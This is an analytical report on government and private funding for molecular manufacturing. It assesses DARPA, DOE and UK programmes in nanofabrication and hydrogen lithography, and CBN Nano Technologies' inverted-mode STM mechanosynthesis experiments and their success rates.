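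Correa also argues that the government has often expanded models that philanthropists tried first. In 2003 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave $100 million for a brain institute, where a coordinated team mapped where genes are active in the mouse brain. The government's later BRAIN Initiative built on that work. Correa's other example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which inspired the National Institutes of Health to offer awards for unusually promising people. This second example supports trying new kinds of funding, but it isn't evidence for X-Labs specifically. Howard Hughes gave individual professors more freedom, whereas X-Labs commit whole teams to one mission.

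### Do universities lose money to X-Labs?

According to Correa, *Science* reported that NSF was cutting research programmes to pay for X-Labs. Correa calls this inaccurate, citing an article in *Nature*, and says the money comes from the budget of NSF's technology directorate, which Congress created to support this sort of work. Some of the suspicion is understandable, because an earlier version of the proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, would have paid for the labs with money "reallocated" from NSF and two other research funders.

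*NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'* (Buntz, 2026) reports that NSF made about 8,800 new research grants in the 2025 financial year, down from 11,000 the year before. X-Labs can't have caused this loss to academics, because NSF didn't announce it until the following financial year.

X-Labs could still make later cuts worse for universities. NSF's budget was $8.75 billion when it announced the initiative, and the $150 million a year for X-Labs is 1.7% of that. The White House proposed cutting the budget by 55% for 2027, while a House subcommittee proposed 20%. If the larger cut went through and NSF protected X-Labs, their share would rise to almost 4%. Even if Correa is right that the money didn't come from another directorate, universities could end up with less than they would have had without X-Labs, because the technology directorate can also fund academics.

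### A founder's reservations

In *Building Science Under Real Constraints*, Henry Lee, who has built an FRO, supports new research organisations but says the FRO is not the only way to do science and doesn't suit every problem. Like Marblestone and Gamick, Lee has found that plenty of scientists want to join. Long-term funding is harder to find. Philanthropists will take an early risk but rarely pay for years of further work, while government money mostly goes to established types of institution. X-Labs might fill that gap for an FRO with good early results.

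Lee's main warning is that a large team formed before a field has the right ideas and tools can "lock in the wrong abstractions" and produce more confusion than insight. Lee thinks small groups should explore such a field first, because they can drop a bad idea quickly.

PTI avoided this danger because a working three-tag method already existed when it launched, and its team could see how to extend the method. A mechanosynthesis FRO would be in a similar position if it aimed to make a known reaction more reliable or to produce a better tip for it, but not if it aimed to design a complete molecular factory.

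## What happened when governments ran goal-driven programmes in nanotechnology?

American and British agencies have run several programmes with goals close to molecular manufacturing. These programmes produced an extremely dense molecular memory and made hydrogen lithography much more automatic, but none produced a machine that builds solid objects atom by atom. Most were small. The consortium that came nearest to the goal, led by the Texas company Zyvex Labs, had about $3 million a year, a tenth of what the average DARPA programme manager oversees.

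### Moletronics: a dense memory with too many faulty parts

DARPA's molecular electronics programme, Moletronics, began around 2000 and aimed to build computer circuits from single molecules and from wires a few nanometres wide. DARPA asked for 10¹¹ devices per square centimetre in its call for proposals, according to Kalil's *DARPA research effort in molecular electronics*, written at the time. A commercial chip then had 10–50 million switches in an area the size of a large postage stamp. Moletronics tested whether a DARPA programme could get molecular parts to work together, but it was not molecular manufacturing, because the molecules arranged themselves instead of being placed by a machine.

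Kwok and Ellenbogen (2002), in *Moletronics*, describe a typical DARPA mixture of competing approaches. Hewlett-Packard and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) put switching molecules at the crossings of a grid of wires. In one version, each molecule consisted of two linked rings, and a voltage closed the switch by rotating one of them. A team from Rice, Yale and Penn State planned to let molecules settle at random and then program whatever circuit resulted. The Naval Research Laboratory tried using a plant virus as scaffolding.

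Teams could change direction, as Charles Lieber's group at Harvard did. It started with carbon nanotubes, found them unreactive and hard to handle, and switched to semiconductor nanowires, with which it soon made working logic circuits. DARPA set up a council of computer architects to advise the chemists, and had teams build and test a small circuit, then simulate a larger one before building it.

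The programme's plan was to have a 16-kilobit memory working by 2004. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard and UCLA managed 16 bits. DARPA continued the work under a new five-year programme, MoleApps, which the National Research Council's *Applications of Molecular Electronics Technology (MoleApps) Program* (2004) summarises. MoleApps had about $10 million in 2007. By then researchers at Caltech and UCLA had made a 160-kilobit memory, ten times the size planned for 2004. It stored 10¹¹ bits per square centimetre, a density that manufacturers expected to reach in 2020, according to Scientific American's *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled*.

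The density target was within reach, but the devices were too unreliable. Cynthia Daniell, the MoleApps manager, says in Robinson's *Molecular Devices Burgeon* that yields were too low for chip makers. Researchers had to invent ways of running a computer in which only 30% of the parts worked. MoleApps also aimed to build a processor as capable as Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, in an area of 100 square micrometres, but in 2007 that was still a plan. According to Datamation's *HP leaps toward next generation memory*, Stanley Williams of Hewlett-Packard had hoped to see molecular memory on sale in five to ten years, but computers still use silicon.

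More management might not have fixed this. Kwok and Ellenbogen admitted that the exact mechanism of the molecular switches "remains something of a mystery", and it is hard to improve the yield of a part when nobody is sure how it works. The field's early results were also less reliable than they looked. Two of the outside experiments that Kwok and Ellenbogen cited as signs of the programme's influence came from Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Laboratories, and later in 2002 investigators found that he had fabricated data. Milestones based on those results would have been too high.

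### Britain's ideas factory

Britain's physical sciences research council asked for something much closer to molecular manufacturing. Philip Moriarty proposed the topic, "software control of matter", and Richard Jones, a fellow physicist who disagrees with him about the best route, directed the exercise. The call, which Jones reproduced in Soft Machines' *Software control of matter at the atomic and molecular scale*, asked for a device or scheme that could arrange atoms or molecules "according to an arbitrary, user-defined blueprint". The council brought together 20–30 researchers from different disciplines for a week in 2007 and set aside £1.5 million for the best ideas.

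Three projects came out of it, as Jones reported in Soft Machines' *New projects for the Software Control of Matter*:

- a machine that would read a stretch of DNA and join molecular building blocks in the matching order
- the assembly of small working devices by positioning molecules and nanoscale blocks
- a "matter compiler", meaning software that would turn a design into assembly instructions

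Each project could expect about £500,000. Over the three to five years that Jones and his readers discussed, that would be £100,000–170,000 a year, enough for one or two researchers and their materials. A reply under Jones's announcement called the charts that scientists draw up for such projects "essentially imaginative", since researchers have to start by trying things to see what works. The council had set an ambitious goal and made specialists talk to each other, but it then gave out what were in effect ordinary grants, with no manager to move money from a failing project to a promising one.

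In 2008 the council also gave Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham about $3 million over five years to attempt mechanosynthesis on diamond. The group did not manage to build diamond this way, and its clearest success was on silicon. In 2011 it reported using a probe to flip the tilt of pairs of surface atoms by force alone. This showed mechanical control of individual atoms, but it changed the angle of a bond without adding anything to the surface.

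### Tip-Based Nanofabrication and the Zyvex consortium

DARPA started its Tip-Based Nanofabrication programme in May 2008. Kenny, its manager, explained in *The Tip-Based Nanofabrication Program* that existing methods made large numbers of structures that were either disordered or identical. Kenny wanted "controlled diversity", meaning that a machine could make each nanowire, nanotube or quantum dot (a speck of material small enough to confine single electrons) with its own chosen size, orientation and position.

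That goal requires control to within nanometres, not atoms. Another DARPA-funded technique, dip-pen nanolithography, uses molecules as ink to draw lines about 10 nanometres wide, or some 25 atoms. Its inventor, Chad Mirkin of Northwestern University, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that it could make resistors, actuators and other devices in the field. The technique is useful, but it was never meant to place every atom according to a design.

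Zyvex's project was more ambitious. In October 2008 the company announced $5 million from DARPA and $4.7 million from a Texas state technology fund, according to Nanowerk's *DARPA and technology fund award $9.7 million grant to atomically precise manufacturing* (2008). Zyvex Labs later described the effort as a five-year, $15 million programme funded equally by DARPA, Texas and the company. The two accounts are consistent if Zyvex contributed about $5 million. The consortium included General Dynamics, Vought Aircraft, the US standards institute NIST and five universities, including the University of Illinois, where Joseph Lyding had developed hydrogen lithography.

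John Randall, who led the work, said it would be the first to allow "robust three-dimensional solid structures" to be built with atomic precision under computer control. The consortium planned to start by making structures one at a time, then make quantum dots in volume at a practical cost. According to Zyvex Labs' *APMC Approach to Atomically Precise Manufacturing (APM)*, the machine would expose chosen areas of silicon by hydrogen lithography, grow new material there by a process that stops by itself after each layer, and repeat with a new pattern until the object was finished. It would then make parts for more machines, which would lower the cost of both the factory and its products.

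The consortium made good progress on the lithography. In one test, its software wrote 100 lines in several minutes, with length errors of less than 10%. The errors came partly from the ceramic that moves the tip, which keeps creeping slightly after the voltage changes.

The later steps went less well. Zyvex Labs lists a more recent project to smooth the silicon that grows over a buried pattern, because the surface is still too rough to place a second pattern accurately above the first. A machine with that problem can make an excellent flat device but is far from building robust solid objects. The consortium also did not reach volume production.

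It did leave something that other laboratories could use. A later US Army programme on silicon quantum computing "essentially paid for" the company's ZyVector control system and put units at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of New South Wales. That is a decent result by the standard of an FRO. But the Army paid for the finished product for a different purpose, some time after DARPA had paid for the riskier work.

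### Atoms to Product

Many materials behave differently when only nanometres across, for instance by melting at a much lower temperature. They tend to lose these properties when manufacturers make them centimetres wide. For its next attempt, DARPA announced ten teams in December 2015 that would try to preserve these properties in systems at least a millimetre in size.

Zyvex, one of the ten, was to make atomically precise parts about a micrometre across. Tiny magnetically levitated robots from the research institute SRI would then assemble them into sensors or into atomic clocks the size of a grain of sand. Working in stages makes sense because a millimetre is a million nanometres, and two stages can cover that range if each produces something a thousand times as long as its parts.

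Few of the other teams needed atomic precision. DARPA's *Atoms to Product* lists artificial ligaments, surgical tools that fold up from flat layers, finely braided wires for radios, and coatings that would reflect up to 98% of infrared light from any angle. Boston University came closer, with a technique for spraying atoms through a moving stencil with a precision of about a nanometre. These are sensible aims for a defence agency, but they show how a broad goal tends to narrow when the funder needs military uses. The programme's name alone could easily lead a reader to overestimate how much DARPA was spending on molecular manufacturing.

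The programme has finished, but DARPA's summary still describes what the teams hoped to do and gives no results. The Government Accountability Office had the same problem when it tried to calculate DARPA's success rate. The gap matters because results from ten teams with a common goal should help the next funder choose.

### The Department of Energy's projects

The US Department of Energy took up atomically precise manufacturing hoping to save energy, and held a workshop on it in August 2015. At the workshop, Drexler proposed self-assembled devices, each a box 50–100 nanometres across, made of folded protein or DNA, with light-driven motors to move its catalyst. The devices would not need a vacuum chamber or microscope tip.

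Stiffness matters in this design because heat makes any small part jiggle, and stiffer parts jiggle less. The average distance is √(kT/s), where kT is the thermal energy and s is the stiffness. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre moves about 0.13 nanometres. If attachment sites are 1 nanometre apart, the catalyst would have to stray about eight times that distance to reach the wrong one, and the chance of that is below one in 10¹⁴. Drexler therefore thought that fairly soft materials could be accurate enough. Nobody had built one of these devices, and a gram of them would contain about 10¹⁵.

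In 2018 the department began five coordinated projects. Two of the largest parts of the effort still used the microscope and involved mostly the same people. Each ran for three years. Zyvex led one, worth $2.9 million, to place single atoms in silicon, with NIST and a small company as partners. The University of Texas at Dallas led the other, worth $3.0 million, to make the microscopes faster, with Zyvex and NIST as partners. The department paid $3.9 million of the combined $5.9 million, and the partners contributed the rest. The department's published targets for the field included an atomically precise circuit covering one square micrometre.

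A two-year project at UCLA, which started in July 2018, was the department's most direct attempt at mechanosynthesis. John Randall had complained in 2007 that nobody had an atomically precise tip, and the UCLA team wanted to carve one. The Department of Energy's *A Radical Tool for 3D Atomically Precise Sculpting* describes the idea:

1. Fix a specially designed molecule to a surface.
2. Shine ultraviolet light on it to create a highly reactive atom.
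3. Lower the microscope tip to within a few tenths of a nanometre, so that the reactive atom bonds to an unwanted atom on the tip.
4. Pull away, leaving the unwanted atom behind.
5. Check the shape of the tip and repeat with a fresh molecule.

The team was due to form the reactive molecules in 2019, then use one in 2020 to image the tip and remove atoms from it. This was ambitious for two years, because the team first had to design and synthesise new molecules, find a hard enough tip material and get an unusual low-temperature microscope working. Only then could it attempt a transfer that nobody had done in three dimensions. If any of these steps had taken a year longer than planned, the money would have run out before the main experiment.

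### What hydrogen lithography gained

The finest line that hydrogen lithography can write hardly changed during these programmes. The Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1997) already showed lines one or two atoms wide. *Atomically-Precise Manufacturing for 2D-Designed Materials* (Owen, 2019), a progress report on the Zyvex project, gave the width in the precise mode as two atoms.

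The lines are so narrow because the rate at which hydrogen comes off rises with about the eighth power of the current. Half a nanometre to the side of the tip, the current might be a tenth as strong, and hydrogen there would come off 100 million times less often. Electron beams, the usual tool for very fine patterns, spread much more and can't make features smaller than about 6 nanometres. When precision matters less, an operator can raise the STM's voltage from about 4 volts to 8 volts and write lines 4 nanometres wide.

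Control over where the lines go improved. Operators used to position the tip by dead reckoning and give every spot the same dose of electrons, without checking whether the hydrogen had gone. By June 2019 the Zyvex team's software could align a pattern with the rows of atoms in the crystal, correct for creep and drift, and write a ten-by-ten array of small boxes automatically. The team could also find a buried device with the microscope and make electrical contact with it, with 99.8% of the contacts working. It had met its main first-year milestone, a device sensitive to single atoms.

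Placing the atoms was harder than writing the pattern. The team wanted each dopant, an atom added to change how silicon conducts, within 0.4 nanometres (about one atomic spacing) of its intended position. Phosphorus from phosphine gas landed one or two spacings away and, at best, 70% of the sites ended up with an atom. At that rate, nine neighbouring sites would all be filled only 4% of the time. To have an even chance of filling a hundred sites, the rate would have to be 99.3%.

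Owen hoped to raise the yield to 100% by using the tip to push each phosphorus atom into the crystal, but in 2019 this was still a proposal. The fallback was to make larger patches with several atoms in each. Zyvex has since found that for many quantum devices, the number of atoms in a patch matters more than the exact position of each atom. This should help sell the equipment, but it also removes some of the pressure to solve exact placement, the problem that matters most for molecular manufacturing.

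The Dallas project was meant to speed up atomically precise manufacturing. *A Platform Technology for High-throughput Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Moheimani, 2019) attributed the slowness to the ceramic actuators that move the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). The controller has to move them slowly because they vibrate if moved too quickly. Moheimani's team was replacing them with microscopic silicon machines driven by electric forces, which are at least ten times as fast and small enough to pack side by side.

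The Department of Energy's *Innovations in Scanning Tunneling Microscope Control Systems for High-throughput Atomically Precise Manufacturing* promised to speed up single-tip lithography more than 1,000 times. If each tip is ten times as fast, that takes about a hundred tips working at once. Output should rise in proportion to the number of tips, because the electrons in an STM cross a tiny gap straight to the surface. Electron beams gain much less from being combined. Zyvex Labs' *Atomically-Precise Nano-Imprint Lithography* points out that a commercial machine with 262,144 beams has only ten times the output, because the electrons in different beams repel each other.

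That assumes the tips survive. If each tip had a 1% chance per hour of crashing into the surface, an array of a thousand would lose about ten an hour, and a crash can ruin the pattern as well as the tip. Owen therefore listed "never crash a tip" among the requirements for an industrial machine.

By June 2019 the Dallas team had met every milestone due by then. The final milestone, due in 2021, was a control system that could respond 20,000 times a second and position a tip to within 0.1 nanometres. But the team planned to finish with only "one or several" of the new microscopes writing at the same time, and to leave large arrays to later research. The project could therefore have met all its milestones without making lithography 1,000 times faster. In 2025 Lyding still gave the top writing speed as about 1,000 nanometres per second, so that increase had evidently not reached ordinary use.

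A tip drawing lines two atoms wide at 1,000 nanometres per second would take about 21 minutes to clear one square micrometre, the size of the department's target circuit. A square centimetre would take about 4,000 years. A thousandfold increase would cut that to four years, but only for one layer and without allowing time for imaging or mistakes. Real circuits wouldn't need the whole surface cleared, but clearing even a tenth of it would take almost five months at the faster rate. Meeting the target would have made hydrogen lithography practical for small, valuable devices, but it would still have been far too slow for manufacturing in Drexler's sense.

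### Too small, or a fair test?

A simple way to compare the budgets is by how many full-time people each would support at $350,000 per person per year, the figure for a mid-sized FRO with equipment included. Universities pay students much less, so the real headcounts would have been higher.

| Effort | Money | Length | Average per year | Full-time people at FRO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoleApps | About $10 million in 2007 | 5 years planned | $10 million in 2007 | 29 |
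| Zyvex consortium | $15 million | 5 years | $3 million | 9 |
| Department of Energy: atom placement | $2.9 million | 3 years | $1 million | 3 |
| Department of Energy: faster microscopes | $3.0 million | 3 years | $1 million | 3 |
| UK ideas factory, all three projects | £1.5 million (almost $3 million) | 3–5 years | $0.6–1 million | 2–3 |
| Mid-sized FRO, for comparison | $35 million | 5 years | $7 million | 20 |

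One could argue from these figures that nobody has tested the idea properly. Nine people is a small team to invent a new kind of factory, and they were not all in one building, because the Zyvex money was spread over about ten organisations. Zyvex's list of government work has 13 entries, each with its own purpose, from better transistors to the simulation of nuclear physics. The company has operated much like Eric Gilliam's contract research firms. That kept it going, but its engineers have had to satisfy a series of customers who mostly wanted something other than a molecular factory.

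The case for calling it a fair test is stronger than it looks from the budgets alone. Although each programme was short, Zyvex, NIST and the University of Texas at Dallas worked together under successive programmes from 2008 to 2021, starting from Lyding's instrument design. Unlike most DARPA programmes, theirs began with a technique that already worked. MoleApps had over three times the consortium's annual budget and several of the best chemistry groups in the United States, and it too stalled because of low yield.

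By 2019 the Zyvex team had dealt with most of the mechanical and software problems on Owen's list, including drift, alignment and electrical contacts. Two of the main problems still open were getting a phosphorus atom into every site and stopping atoms from moving out of place when the silicon is heated. Both depend on how atoms behave on a surface, so a better control system alone would not solve either. This favours the view that chemistry is the harder obstacle, although the project still had two years left and only a handful of people to try alternatives.

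A larger team, however, could probably have gone further and faster. Building a hundred reliable tips is expensive but familiar engineering, and the Department of Energy chose to fund only the first few. Even if a larger team had failed, its attempt would have been more instructive than not trying.

The programmes were a modest but reasonable test of goal-driven funding for hydrogen lithography, and the funding produced steady improvement. They provide much less evidence about mechanosynthesis. The Nottingham grant and the two-year UCLA project were the only efforts covered here that set out to do mechanosynthesis on solid surfaces, and neither had the staff to screen many tips or reactions in parallel. Moletronics and Tip-Based Nanofabrication don't add to that evidence, because their teams were working on different problems.

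## What has one company's dedicated team achieved in mechanosynthesis?

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, can add and remove atoms by mechanical contact at sites its researchers choose, and most of its attempts succeed. Its largest carbon pattern so far has 18 atoms. No government programme got this far with mechanosynthesis, but none planned to spend nearly as much on it. The company is therefore the closest the field has to a test of what a large full-time team can do.

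### A banknote printer's research project

The theory behind the work is older than the company. In 2000 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to design a factory built mainly of diamond that would make diamond products. They and their colleagues calculated how a tool might place pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Damian Allis worked on those calculations and is now on the company's team. In the Somewhereville blog post *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, he recalls that the last papers of this kind came out in 2011. After that the researchers filed patents instead.

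The years between are poorly documented. According to nextbigfuture's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, which relies here on an AI-generated summary, the company grew out of a secretive start-up called Nanofactory Inc. that hired its second employee in 2009. The history is clearer from 2017, when Canadian Bank Note Company, a family-owned printer of currency and passports, launched CBN Nano Technologies. About a year later it bought the nanotechnology assets of a California firm, and many of that firm's researchers moved to Ottawa.

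The Government of Canada put C$40 million into a project with a total budget of C$220 million, or about US$170 million at the time (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). BetaKit reported that Canadian Bank Note was to supply the other C$180 million. The company hoped to make security features that counterfeiters could never copy. Gordon McKechnie, a senior executive there, said the idea was decades old but nobody before had been willing to pay to find out whether it would work (Henderson, *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, 2019).

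The project was meant to last five years, at an average of about US$34 million a year. That is eleven times the annual budget of the Zyvex consortium and almost five times that of a mid-sized FRO. The planned total exceeds the $150 million that Richard Jones thought would significantly enlarge the field. No public source shows how much the company has spent.

The team's size is also uncertain. Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* reported about 70 staff in July 2019 and a plan to reach nearly 300. No later headcount is public. One of the company's 2026 papers has 58 authors, all current or former staff, so the team probably has at least several dozen people.

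In 2019, McKechnie expected to show "within the next year or two" that the idea could work. The company's first experimental paper appeared in August 2025, eight years after its launch and six years after the government grant. Its researchers may have had good results much earlier and kept them secret while they applied for patents.

### How inverted-mode STM works

In an ordinary STM, the operator rarely knows which atoms are at the end of the needle, and those atoms can change whenever the needle touches something. This is a nuisance for imaging and a much bigger problem for chemistry, because the end of the needle is one of the two reactants. In 2007, John Randall identified the lack of an atomically precise tip as the main difficulty.

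The company's answer is to swap the two sides, an approach Barrera and colleagues call inverted-mode STM. The moving part is a blunt piece of silicon, and the building happens on its flat top. Molecules standing on the opposite surface serve as the needles. Chemists synthesise these molecules, so they all have the same structure.

The company's standard tool molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom at the top. Three flexible legs end in oxygen atoms that bond to silicon. Above the germanium are two carbon atoms in a line, capped by an iodine atom that keeps them from reacting too soon. The researchers use it like this:

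1. Etch a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall into a silicon chip and heat it to 1,200 °C for five minutes in a vacuum. The point becomes blunt, leaving a clean terrace tens of nanometres wide on which every atom is in a regular row.
2. Scatter tool molecules thinly over another piece of silicon, mount the chip facing it, and cool both to about 4 kelvin (−269 °C).
3. Scan the chip across the molecules. Each upright molecule acts as an STM needle and produces an image of the terrace, which the operator uses to choose a building site.
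4. Raise the voltage to about 4 volts to knock the iodine off one molecule. This exposes a highly reactive carbon atom.
5. Line up that carbon with the site, set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together. If nothing changes, repeat the approach a twentieth of a nanometre deeper.
6. Move the chip over a fresh molecule and use it to take an image of the result.

Some molecules land in the wrong position, but they give faint images or none, so the operator can avoid them. The operator can also bring one molecule after another to the same site, which makes it possible to build something in several steps.

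Much of the progress came from preparing the silicon chip. The team first tried to shape a silicon tip inside the microscope by pressing it into the surface and passing a current through it. Most attempts failed, and getting a usable tip took from a few hours to a month. The heated chips are ready in minutes, and the team can clean each one at least a dozen times by reheating it.

The UCLA team had a similar plan for carving a microscope tip using molecules fixed to a surface, but had only two years to carry it out.

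The company's August 2025 paper reported experiments with a simpler molecule, a single germanium atom with four short arms. Three arms bond to the silicon and the fourth points upwards. The experiments showed that such a molecule could stand on silicon with a reactive group facing away from the surface, but they did not include building anything with it.

### Removing hydrogen, and hitting the right atom

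The company's best-known result is from Barrera and colleagues, who removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. In seven of those 27, the tool removed an atom other than the intended one, so it hit its exact target in 20 of 28 trials, or 71%.

The team then tried to remove a second hydrogen next to the first, to make a pair of reactive sites. All 24 trials removed a single atom, and 21 produced the intended pair. Multiplying the rates at which the two steps removed the intended atom gives a 62% chance of removing both correctly.

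In the one outright failure, the tool molecule seems to have broken between two approaches. The next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area, so the team had to coat the chip again. Less seriously, a reactive site can hop to the neighbouring silicon atom, and the operator can sometimes make it hop back by scanning over it.

### Placing carbon

To add carbon, Cowie and colleagues first removed two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms, using voltage pulses, as in hydrogen lithography, instead of mechanical contact. They then brought an activated tool up under the gap. Its end carbon bonded to one of the bare silicon atoms, and as the tool pulled away, the bond between the carbon pair and the germanium broke. According to the researchers' calculations, the pair then briefly stood upright before tipping over and bonding to the second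 bare silicon atom, forming a bridge.

The researchers could place another pair beside the first, or push a second pair into an existing bridge to make a chain of four carbon atoms. They tested the four steps needed to build two such chains side by side:

| Step | Successes | Success rate | Plausible range (95%) | Chance of reaching this point without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% | 93% |
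| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% | 91% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% | 83% |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% | 70% |

The full sequence puts eight carbon atoms in place and should work about 70% of the time. The team also placed nine separate pairs in the shape of an X. If each pair had a 93% chance of success, the chance of getting all nine right the first time was about 52%.

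The pairs stayed intact for days or weeks in the cold microscope. Nobody had previously reported the four-atom bridge. Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine of those failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead of leaving its carbon behind.

The last step may be harder because a finished chain is already next to the target. The new carbon could bond to that chain by mistake. Several failures produced the same unwanted shape, which fits this explanation. But there were only 32 attempts, so chance could also partly explain the lower success rate.

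### Changing one atom in the tool

On silicon without the hydrogen coating, the same tool was much less predictable. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool left its carbon on the surface in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%, and that the carbon settled into any of three arrangements. In many other attempts, the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

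The outcome depends on which bond breaks when the tool pulls away. If the bond between the carbon pair and the germanium breaks, the carbon stays on the chip. If the bonds holding a silicon atom in the surface break, the tool takes the silicon with it. The researchers wanted a tool that would only remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more strongly. They also shortened the legs so the molecule had fewer ways to attach to the surface.

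The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. A laboratory can reach 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than liquid helium. The team also used the new tool to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence, making an L-shaped pit, whereas the old tool could make specific arrangements of only about five steps.

A tool that succeeds in all 100 attempts could still have a true success rate as low as about 96%, by the statistical method the company uses for its other results. At that rate, a run of 100 steps would be free of errors only about one time in fifty.

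The researchers can't yet predict every outcome from theory either. According to their calculations, the original tool's germanium–carbon bond is very slightly stronger than the new carbon–silicon bond, but on hydrogen-coated silicon the germanium–carbon bond nearly always breaks. The energies are so close that small errors in the calculation could reverse the order, so the team has to determine by experiment which bond breaks.

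### How far would these success rates go?

If each step works 93% of the time, about one in 1,400 runs of 100 steps will be free of errors. At the 84% measured for the last carbon step, about one in 24 million will be.

Inspection could improve these odds enormously, because inverted-mode STM already produces an image after every step. Suppose the operator always notices a failure, can undo a certain share of failures without damaging anything nearby, and then tries the step again. With a 93% success rate for each attempt, the results would be:

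| Share of failures the operator can undo | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07% |
| Half | 2.5% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 93% |
| All | 100% |

If the operator could undo every failure, completing 100 steps at a 93% success rate would take about 108 attempts on average, so repair would add little time. Raising the success rate of each step to 95% without repair would leave the chance of completing all 100 steps at about 0.6%. A team may therefore gain more from learning to undo mistakes than from that increase in the success rate.

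The company has shown only simple repairs. In one silicon experiment, a tool dislodged two atoms but carried away only one, and the operator used another tool to pick up the other. Nobody has reported removing a misplaced carbon pair. If the team could undo only the nine carbon failures that involved a lost hydrogen atom, the chance of completing 100 steps would be about 1%.

Speed is a bigger problem. The microscope performs one reaction at a time, and each tool molecule can deliver its carbon only once. The company hasn't shown a way to reload the tools, so a structure with 100 pairs of carbon atoms would use up at least 100 tools. If each placement took ten minutes, including the images, one microscope adding two atoms at a time would need about 1,700 years to build a cube of diamond 100 nanometres wide, which contains about 176 million atoms. Drexler's target of a million operations per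 second is 600 million times as fast.

Automation could reduce this time, and a chip with many terraces might allow several reactions at once. But each terrace would need a tool molecule in the right place beneath it, and the molecules currently land at random.

### What the results settle

The experiments answer Richard Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection for at least one useful reaction, because the tool holds its carbon while moving and releases it at the target. They also show that chemists can change what a tool does by redesigning it. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have proved to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions" in these systems. Cryonics supporters have a reason to welcome the results, because they hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but this conclusion fits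 the data.

Smalley was partly right about unwanted reactions. On bare silicon, the original tool gave several different products, much as he predicted. It became reliable only when the researchers coated the silicon with hydrogen and opened exactly two sites, leaving the carbon with little else to bond to. A builder can therefore control the reaction, but has to prepare the site as carefully as the tool. This is manageable on a flat, regular surface, but would be harder on a half-finished machine part, where almost every site has different neighbours.

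Surfaces also rearrange themselves. When the team removed silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind formed a new pair across the gap between them. Anyone planning a long sequence of steps would have to predict such movements or check for them after each step.

Smalley's "very, very short list" of reliable reactions now has about four entries: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding carbon to silicon and adding carbon to carbon. The team has reported adding only two-carbon units. According to Biostasis, the team's conference abstracts describe work on versions of these units that carry hydrogen. Some of these versions have two different ends, so the team would need to control which way round they land. The company hasn't reported building diamond, which was Freitas and Merkle's original goal.

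These results therefore show that mechanical positioning can direct chemical reactions. They provide little evidence about whether a molecular factory could be fast or cheap enough to be useful, the question the National Research Council left open in 2006.

Other laboratories do not appear to have repeated any of this work. An independent check would be valuable because the team identifies its products mostly by comparing STM images with computer simulations. The team has made one check itself, reported in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026). It produced two-carbon structures on silicon from ordinary gases and found the same three arrangements as in the mechanical experiments, which makes it less likely that the team has misidentified them.

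An outside group would have to build a lot first. Barrera and colleagues explain how to make the chips, and the company's chemists have described how to synthesise the molecules, but the microscope is custom-made. The company also treats the data behind the silicon experiments as intellectual property, although academics can ask for access. The hydrogen paper was still under peer review in June 2026, according to the abstract for Thanabalasingam's *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (2026), a talk at a Canadian physics congress.

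### Was it the organisation, the money or the time?

This work needed many kinds of specialist at once. Chemists synthesised the tools, engineers etched the chips and built the microscopes, programmers corrected for drift, and theorists worked out what the images showed. A new tool molecule was of little use without a clean chip to test it on, and vice versa. Supporters of FROs say universities struggle with this sort of project. Few doctoral students or young professors could have gone eight years without publishing their main results.

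The company also had far more money than academic groups. It planned to spend more than fifty times what Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham received for its attempt at diamond mechanosynthesis. A university department with that budget might have done equally well, or it might have split the money among ten professors pursuing different ideas. We can't tell which, because there is no comparison group.

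An FRO might not have lasted long enough. A five-year FRO starting with the 2019 funding would have closed in 2024, before the company published any of these experiments. A reviewer who held the team to McKechnie's forecast could have stopped it in 2021. Canadian Bank Note's owners could be more patient because they were spending their own money and didn't need to show outsiders results.

That patience came with secrecy, which an FRO is supposed to avoid. The company must know a lot about molecules that fell over, broke or reacted in the wrong place. Other groups could have learned from those failures years ago, but they still can't see most of them. If the owners lost interest, much of this knowledge could disappear when the staff moved on.

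The team also relied heavily on earlier research, much of it from universities. Hydrogen lithography came from Joseph Lyding's group at Illinois. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used an STM to break the bond between carbon and iodine, and the company activates its tools by breaking the same bond. In 2017 Robert Wolkow's group at the University of Alberta bonded single hydrogen atoms to silicon by mechanical contact, roughly the reverse of the company's first reaction. Taleana Huff, the lead author of that paper, also co-wrote the company's four main papers. A dedicated team in 1995 would have had neither these techniques nor people trained to use them.

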